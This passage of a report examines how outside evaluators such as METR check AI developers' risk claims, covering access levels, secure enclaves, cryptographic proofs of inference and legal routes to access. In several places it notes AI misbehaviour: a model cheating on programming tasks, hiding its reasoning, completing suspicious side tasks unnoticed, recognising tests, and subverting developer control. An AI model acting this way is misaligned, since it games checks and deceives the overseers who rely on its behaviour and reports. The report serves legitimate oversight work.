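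METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and had assumed they were true. The statements are also narrower than they appear. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, such as rewards for final answers that happen to favour models with discreet reasoning. Evidence might also undermine METR's results without directly contradicting them. An evaluator should copy qualifiers such as "direct" exactly, because a paraphrase can easily turn a limited assurance into a general one.

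Some assessments now rest mostly on information from the developer. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of API access, and its earlier measurements of other models provided some context. But if the 212 scores were all wrong in the same direction, those few tests might not have revealed it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning text and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire.

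### Cross-checking an answer

After reading Anthropic's checklist answers in 2025, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's good faith for most of the checklist.

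One interview is a weak check. Suppose an answer is false and each employee has a 30% chance of both knowing this and revealing it. A single interview would miss the problem 70% of the time, and the evaluator would need nine independent interviews to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Volunteers may also be unusually loyal or unusually critical, so the evaluator should choose people by the job they did.

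METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, so that someone who knew an answer was wrong could object. This check conflicts with the interviews, which work best with people who have not read the answers. An evaluator who wants both checks should hold the interviews first.

The most important error was Anthropic's initial answer that training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning text. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The pressure mattered because METR's main disagreement with the report was about whether Opus 4 could pursue bad goals without writing about them. METR still considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

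METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which measure how much more computing power an older training method would have needed to reach the same performance. Anthropic had used these estimates to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. The company also gave METR details on whether the model's final score on a programming benchmark matched a forecast made early in its training. A false compute estimate would have had to be consistent with those details, but they also came from Anthropic. Another outside evaluator can provide a more independent check, and Anthropic allowed METR to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

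### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

METR doubted that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's goals were sensitive enough. The model could probably recognise the scenarios as artificial, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. For example, METR had seen the model cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

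Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during the review, and METR marked where private answers had changed its assessment. One such answer concerned an automated scan of reinforcement learning environments for tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments but that people had done a basic check of those. Based on this and other details, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

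Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. In another answer, it then told METR that the experiment behind this result had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

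Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original report. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses Anthropic addressed only after METR pointed them out.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the software around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

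At first, three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But in correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

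The survey's small size matters more than the miscount. If the 16 people surveyed were a random sample of staff, no positive answers would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff believing that the model met the threshold, at 95% confidence. Leaving out the missing answer raises this limit to 18%, and counting it as positive raises it to 26%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a more serious problem in the answer options. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Even 16 negative answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

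Contacting only the employees with worrying answers can also bias a survey. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees believe a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six employees then give positive answers, three of them by mistake. Follow-up conversations with those six would correct the three mistakes and leave three positive answers, one fewer than the true number, because nobody would contact the believer who ticked "unlikely". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

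METR had another reason to distrust such surveys. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. This is a reasonable basis for a judgement about Opus 4.6, but much of the evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and it would not be available for a model that a company used only internally.

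### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast.

METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the public wording as "not yet by a factor of 2" and describes a less certain private text, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an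 acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but it left out that this estimate was only 1.5% below 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 10%, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

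Comparing a company's public and private texts line by line can therefore be useful even when the evaluator cannot verify either. METR had found a smaller discrepancy in the February report, which omitted the word "modest" from its description of the software improvements in the survey question. This made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

### Four companies in one report

Reviewing one company's report leaves the company in charge of the questions and the format. In early 2026, METR tried a different process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The subject was whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The process had four stages:

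1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but had no right to approve it.

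METR made minor edits in response to comments on the draft. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

A company could leave at any time before approving the disclosure of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. METR offered this option to encourage companies to join, but undisclosed exits could make a future report misleading. If ten companies joined, three had a serious problem and two of those three left, readers would see a problem at one of eight companies instead of three of ten.

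METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out claims it can't solidly defend is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a loss for regulators and customers who want to know which company manages the risk best.

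### What to publish

Contracts determine how much of a confidential assessment the public can read. METR's reviews usually state these terms, which the table summarises.

| Subject and date of review | Company's power over publication | Effect reported by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor objection |
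| February report on automated research, spring 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Approval of non-public information, but not of the report | Some supporting details removed |
| August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor changes to wording and method |
| August report on automated research, November 2026 | Redaction | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

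A company's veto over publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows that a harsh draft might not appear. The veto also distorts the published record, since readers see only the reviews the company didn't block. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that it was subject to such a veto and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

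When a company redacts evidence, the evaluator can say whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage reports by how much they covered, the reasons given for them, how they balanced commercial interests with transparency, and how much they mattered to METR's disagreements. It found the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report broadly justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

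Such statements become harder to assess as companies redact more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgement, but it doesn't let them check that judgement.

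Confidential access also limits what evaluators say elsewhere. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, uses animal codenames for unreleased models, and tells staff to base any comments about developers on public information. Outsiders therefore cannot treat an evaluator's silence about a company as a sign that the evaluator found nothing wrong.

### When developers consider outside assessment appropriate

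The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, supports third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts" to complement developers' internal work. It considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a dangerous level of capability, when a developer introduces new safeguards, or when testing requires specialised or classified knowledge. For models far below dangerous capability levels, it suggests that targeted checks of the developer's own work may be enough.

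The Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's results, testing its claims with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. METR's reviews of risk reports are mostly confirmation. The Forum acknowledges that such reviews are limited because documents describe how safeguards should work and may not show how they perform under stress. Repeating the developer's tests would catch some errors a document review cannot, but it is expensive and may require information the developer wants to protect.

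This approach saves scarce expert time for the riskiest models, but it depends on knowing how close a model is to a threshold, and the developer usually makes that judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on the survey of 16 employees, and only an outside review showed how little the survey established. METR instead wants periodic outside assessments of internal AI use across the industry, whether or not a developer considers its model dangerous enough to need one.

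### If the developer is not candid

A developer's assurance is stronger evidence if the developer would be unlikely to give it when it was false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that training taught a model to hide its reasoning, and the developer says it did not. If the developer would have admitted the problem 80% of the time, the assurance lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would have admitted the problem only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 8%. If it would have given the assurance whether or not the problem existed, the probability stays at 10%.

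A developer can disclose a problem only if it knows about the problem and is willing to admit it. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure may have been an honest mistake, but until Anthropic investigated, its answer was the same one a lying company would have given METR. Asking how a developer knows something is therefore as important as asking whether it is true.

Information that harms the developer's case is easier to believe. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing the failed scans or the missing survey answer. Such admissions are good evidence of the problems they describe, but they don't show that the developer has disclosed everything, because a dishonest company could admit small faults to make its other answers more convincing.

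Specific answers are more useful than general ones because an evaluator can check them against other evidence. A false statement that the model "performs as expected" is hard to expose, while a false benchmark score might conflict with the evaluator's own test. For an unreleased model that outsiders cannot query, the evaluator may only be able to check the company's answers against its own documents and what its staff say.

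A company's answer creates a record that can be checked later, even if nobody can check it now. If an employee, a court case or an investigation reveals the training logs, the evaluator can compare them with the answer. The public can make the same comparison only if the evaluator has the right to publish the answer. METR was unable to publish Anthropic's responses to the 2025 checklist.

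## Proposals for structured access and for proof without disclosure

METR could check most of Anthropic's answers only against other information from Anthropic. Researchers have proposed two ways for evaluators to rely less on a developer's word. The developer can let evaluators study the model through a controlled channel without giving them a copy. It can also use special hardware or cryptography to prove one fact about the model while keeping the rest secret.

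### From structured access to a research API

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep models on their own servers and offer controlled interactions with them instead of publishing the weights. People who have the weights can both copy and use them. Once a developer has shared the weights, it cannot take them back or stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

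A developer that keeps the model file to itself can impose two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose, and which of its abilities they can use. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, which approved users could access through a web page or an API under OpenAI's rules.

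Shevlane mainly wanted to protect the public from misuse, but also suggested that academics could run interpretability tests on a private model remotely. Use controls deny ordinary customers things that evaluators often need, such as a version without safeguards or the freedom to fine-tune on harmful examples. In a 2023 report for the Oxford Martin School, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access researchers need and proposed a research API, an interface with more functions than the commercial one. A researcher could request token probabilities, a different sampling method or the activations at one layer. The developer's servers would do the calculation and return the result without releasing the weights.

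In the strongest version of structured access, the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. A research API still requires some trust, because the developer operates the servers and could watch the tests or alter the results.

Lavinda found that even the credits and accounts that academics now receive may not authorise the research they are meant for. Nine of the ten programmes studied specified who could apply, but five to seven did not specify who was liable for how the access was used. Eight or nine did not clearly establish that a researcher could start the intended work without further approval from their institution.

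The last figure is uncertain because it includes unclear cases and because two coding passes by a language model agreed on this point only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.275, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lavinda also describes holding one award, a workspace for 25 people at a US university that required a review even of free AI tools. Lavinda asked the university for approval and received an automated ticket but no substantive reply in 18 days. The developer could count this as access granted, although the university had not authorised the planned team research.

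### Three levels of access for dangerous-capability tests

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three access levels (AL). Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
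|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, and the option to switch off filters | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Tool settings and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
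| AL3 | Activations, gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading developers. As far as they could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

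More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. With token probabilities, an evaluator needs fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator with only a week to test the model can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents. A full description of the training data is also a poor substitute for access to the model's internals if the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

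Practice falls furthest short in testing time. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the 20-day minimum for AL1. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model and then release a version that differs from the one tested.

### Four levels of assurance

The three access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues instead rank audits by how far readers can rely on the conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The audits cover a company's conduct as well as its models.

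| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, read selected documents and interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating a sample of internal tests, reading decision records and checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence, selective reporting of results, policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud, secret training runs |
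| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Use several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and destructive tests of hardware samples | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion techniques unknown to the system's designers |

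Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. Their estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment beginning soon.

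AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in whether the auditors base their conclusions on the company's statements or on evidence they gathered themselves. By that measure, METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was closer to AAL-1, because it relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores and questionnaire answers. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can, such as a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty.

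The levels in the two schemes do not correspond. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities, while AL1 provides neither logits nor probabilities. The term "level 1" is therefore ambiguous in a report that doesn't name the scheme.

The AALs are also untested as measures of confidence. Their descriptions list the kinds of problem auditors could find but do not estimate how often auditors would find them. Several people who wrote the scheme work for organisations that might carry out such audits. A company could test the scheme the way researchers test audits of models, for example by removing a safety approval from its records and seeing whether auditors at each level notice.

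### Testing a hidden model in a secure enclave

Some disputes concern a single fact, such as a model's score on a private test. A secure enclave can settle these without a long audit. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and on exactly what it may reveal. Both can read its code.
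2. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, using a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The statement includes a cryptographic hash of the program.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The developer sends its weights in encrypted form and the evaluator does the same with the questions. Only the agreed program can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.
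5. The enclave signs the result together with hashes of the program, the weights and the questions, so that anyone can later check what produced it.

In what researchers call an attestable audit, the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

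The model runs more or less normally inside an enclave, so the test avoids the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof, but everyone must trust the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that an attestation depends on the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that the protection Nvidia declares for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters if the developer under audit owns the machine, so a data centre that neither side controls would be a better place for the test.

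Enclaves also create practical problems. The protocol relies on particular chips, and Song notes that it does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that serves its model on those chips would have to test it on different hardware. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time.

### Proving that an output came from a committed model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that applies this to language models. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Such a system works in five steps:

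1. **Conversion.** The provider rewrites the model to use only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the hardware and the order of operations, which makes an exact proof impossible.
2. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a short code calculated from the weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the provider cannot later substitute different ones without failing the check.
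3. **Inference.** The model answers a prompt, and the provider records the intermediate values.
4. **Proof.** The provider commits to those values and then answers random checks that would almost certainly expose a wrong calculation. It has to derive the checks from a hash of its own commitments, so it cannot choose values to suit them.
5. **Verification.** The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without needing the weights.

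A simple example shows why random checks work. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If *C* is wrong, the equation still holds with probability at most 1/*q*, where *q* is the number of values that each entry of *r* can take in the finite arithmetic these systems use. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. The checker has to see the matrices in this example, but real proof systems use related checks on committed values, so the checker does not need the weights.

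*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival to FlashProve that draws its random checks from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. The table compares the two systems, using FlashProve figures from Solberg and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) |
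| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to running the model | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times, across three models |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
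| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because FlashProve is measured against a fast commercial-style setup and Sable against its own whole-number version of the model. Both overheads are far below earlier figures. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an earlier system took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

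An evaluator needs 3,000 requests to support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%. At these speeds, FlashProve could generate proofs for 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in just under eight hours on one GPU, after a one-off commitment that takes about 39 minutes. The proofs would take up about 56 GB, and checking them would take around 17 hours on a single thread. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $190 for 3,000 of them.

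By default, each FlashProve proof would cover only one token, the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional setting covers every token of a saved reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short by the provider would still pass as complete. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also warns that the technical paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

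Sable's proofs cover more but reveal some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs, a number reached in fewer than seven tests of 3,000 requests each. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, where an evaluator wants to know whether a reseller is running the advertised model.

### Whole-number models and spot checks

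Both systems prove what a whole-number version of the model did, but providers normally serve the original. FlashProve's version ranks a different token as most likely than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, and if the differences were independent, the two versions would match throughout a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. Models' own replies are more predictable than the encyclopedia text used in this comparison, so the versions would probably match more often in practice. Still, a provider that wanted a proof for every reply would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser match.

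Song proposes checking the original model instead. The provider serves the model as usual and records the computation, then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within normal rounding error. If half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a selection that misses the bad parts would succeed with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴¹.

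The method's weakness is that, at Song's default settings, it deliberately allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Lowering this limit to 10% requires 691 samples wherever the default uses 105, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, affect most of the computation and would fail the default test. The method is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes on a GPU.

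### What a valid proof leaves open

Proofs of this kind could establish that customers use the same model that an auditor tested, whereas statistical identity tests can only provide evidence of it. The evaluator would publish the model's commitment with the test results, and customers could ask for proofs that their replies came from the same weights. A provider that gave auditors a special model could not produce valid proofs for replies from a different one. This works only if some customers ask for proofs and the provider cannot tell in advance which ones will.

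A valid proof shows that a computation happened as stated, but it does not show that the test was good. An enclave would sign a score whether the questions were written well or badly, and a model that recognises a test can behave well inside an enclave too. In the dispute over o3, a signed record of the weights, problems and computing budget behind OpenAI's 25% score could have shown how its run differed from Epoch AI's, but not whether OpenAI had tuned its tools to problems it had already seen.

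Claims about training are harder to prove. Suppose a developer loads its training data into an enclave, where an agreed program searches for a newspaper's archive and finds nothing. The signed result applies only to the files the developer loaded. To show that those files produced the model, the developer would have to prove the training computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single step of a kind of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of steps, each of which uses more compute.

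### Legal routes to access

Developers can decline to use any of these methods unless a law requires otherwise. The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest access powers, but it gives them to a regulator, not to universities or nonprofits. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or by other means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

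The Act's voluntary Code of Practice goes further for outside evaluators. Signatories agree to give them "appropriate" access, which may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own access levels, but this is their interpretation, and the Code does not specify which kinds of access each standard requires. For monitoring after release, signatories must let outside evaluators use the model version with the fewest safeguards and see its chain of thought. Developers still choose the evaluators and have considerable discretion over what access is "appropriate".

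The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It also requires independent audits of these services, and Tlaie and Farrell cite the auditors' access to source code and all relevant data as a precedent for AI. The law covers AI systems only as part of these services, so it does not help researchers study a model sold through an API. Researchers have also found errors in data from TikTok and Meta, so the right to request data does not guarantee its accuracy.

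California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The law does not give outsiders access to models, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could face legal consequences if later evidence contradicts a claim it published.

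### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

A right of access would not help researchers who test a product without permission. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that independent evaluators lack legal protection, so many don't report the flaws they find. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors that includes legal wording for developers to adopt, a standard form for reporting flaws, rewards for finding them and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company.

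A safe harbour for researchers is a promise not to punish those who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It could be a company policy or a law. A company's promise can rule out a lawsuit or account suspension by that company, but it does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The EU's Code of Practice includes a limited version. Signatories agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give access to for monitoring, if the evaluators meet conditions such as responsible disclosure. The commitment does not protect researchers who have only an ordinary account.

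Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practice. They also want someone to remain liable for any harm. These conditions would keep attackers from posing as researchers, but they could exclude ordinary users and small research groups if "best practice" came to mean formal accreditation.

The terms of a safe harbour would determine which audit methods it protects. If researchers had to register their accounts with the company in advance, they could no longer compare an audit account with ordinary ones. They could instead register the study with a neutral body, such as the proposed reporting centre, and reveal the accounts afterwards.

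### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about theft, since stolen weights would let a competitor or a hostile government run the model without paying for its training. Tlaie and Farrell list attacks by states among the threats to remote evaluations. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but considered this unfeasible in 2025. Some evaluators have since begun to work that way. The usual reply to the worry about theft is that evaluators do not need a copy of the weights, because a research API or an enclave can run white-box tests and return only the results.

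Even the results can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to work out a model's internal dimensions. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of every action reduce these risks, and other industries already use them. Developers have offered fine-tuning and token probabilities to some customers, so it is hard to argue that vetted evaluators cannot have them. The trade-secret objection is more convincing for detailed training-data recipes, which a competitor could copy after reading them once.

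Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold logs than to withhold models, because logs contain users' conversations. An evaluator who needs only a count, such as how many conversations set off a safety filter, could send a program to run on the logs and receive the total. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Someone would have to check the summaries, since the model might leave out the evidence the evaluator is looking for.

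Evaluators could also misuse what they receive. An evaluator with access to a model without safeguards could ask it for help with a cyberattack, and criminals could use a leaked list of ways around the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this risk when they gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the design and known flaws, so that the institutes could look for more weaknesses. Structured access makes misuse easier to detect and stop because the developer can monitor queries and close an account. But monitoring also lets the developer see the evaluator's questions and prepare for the next test. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend test environments that prevent leaks without letting the audited company watch.

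## Evaluating from inside the company

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators in their offices, but on very different terms.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cites as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

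Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the permissions of the team's six members as almost equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, and it also supplied equipment and workspace. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access to Anthropic and narrower rights to publish.

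A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internals). The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

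| Evaluator | Team and time | Subject | Models and documents | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
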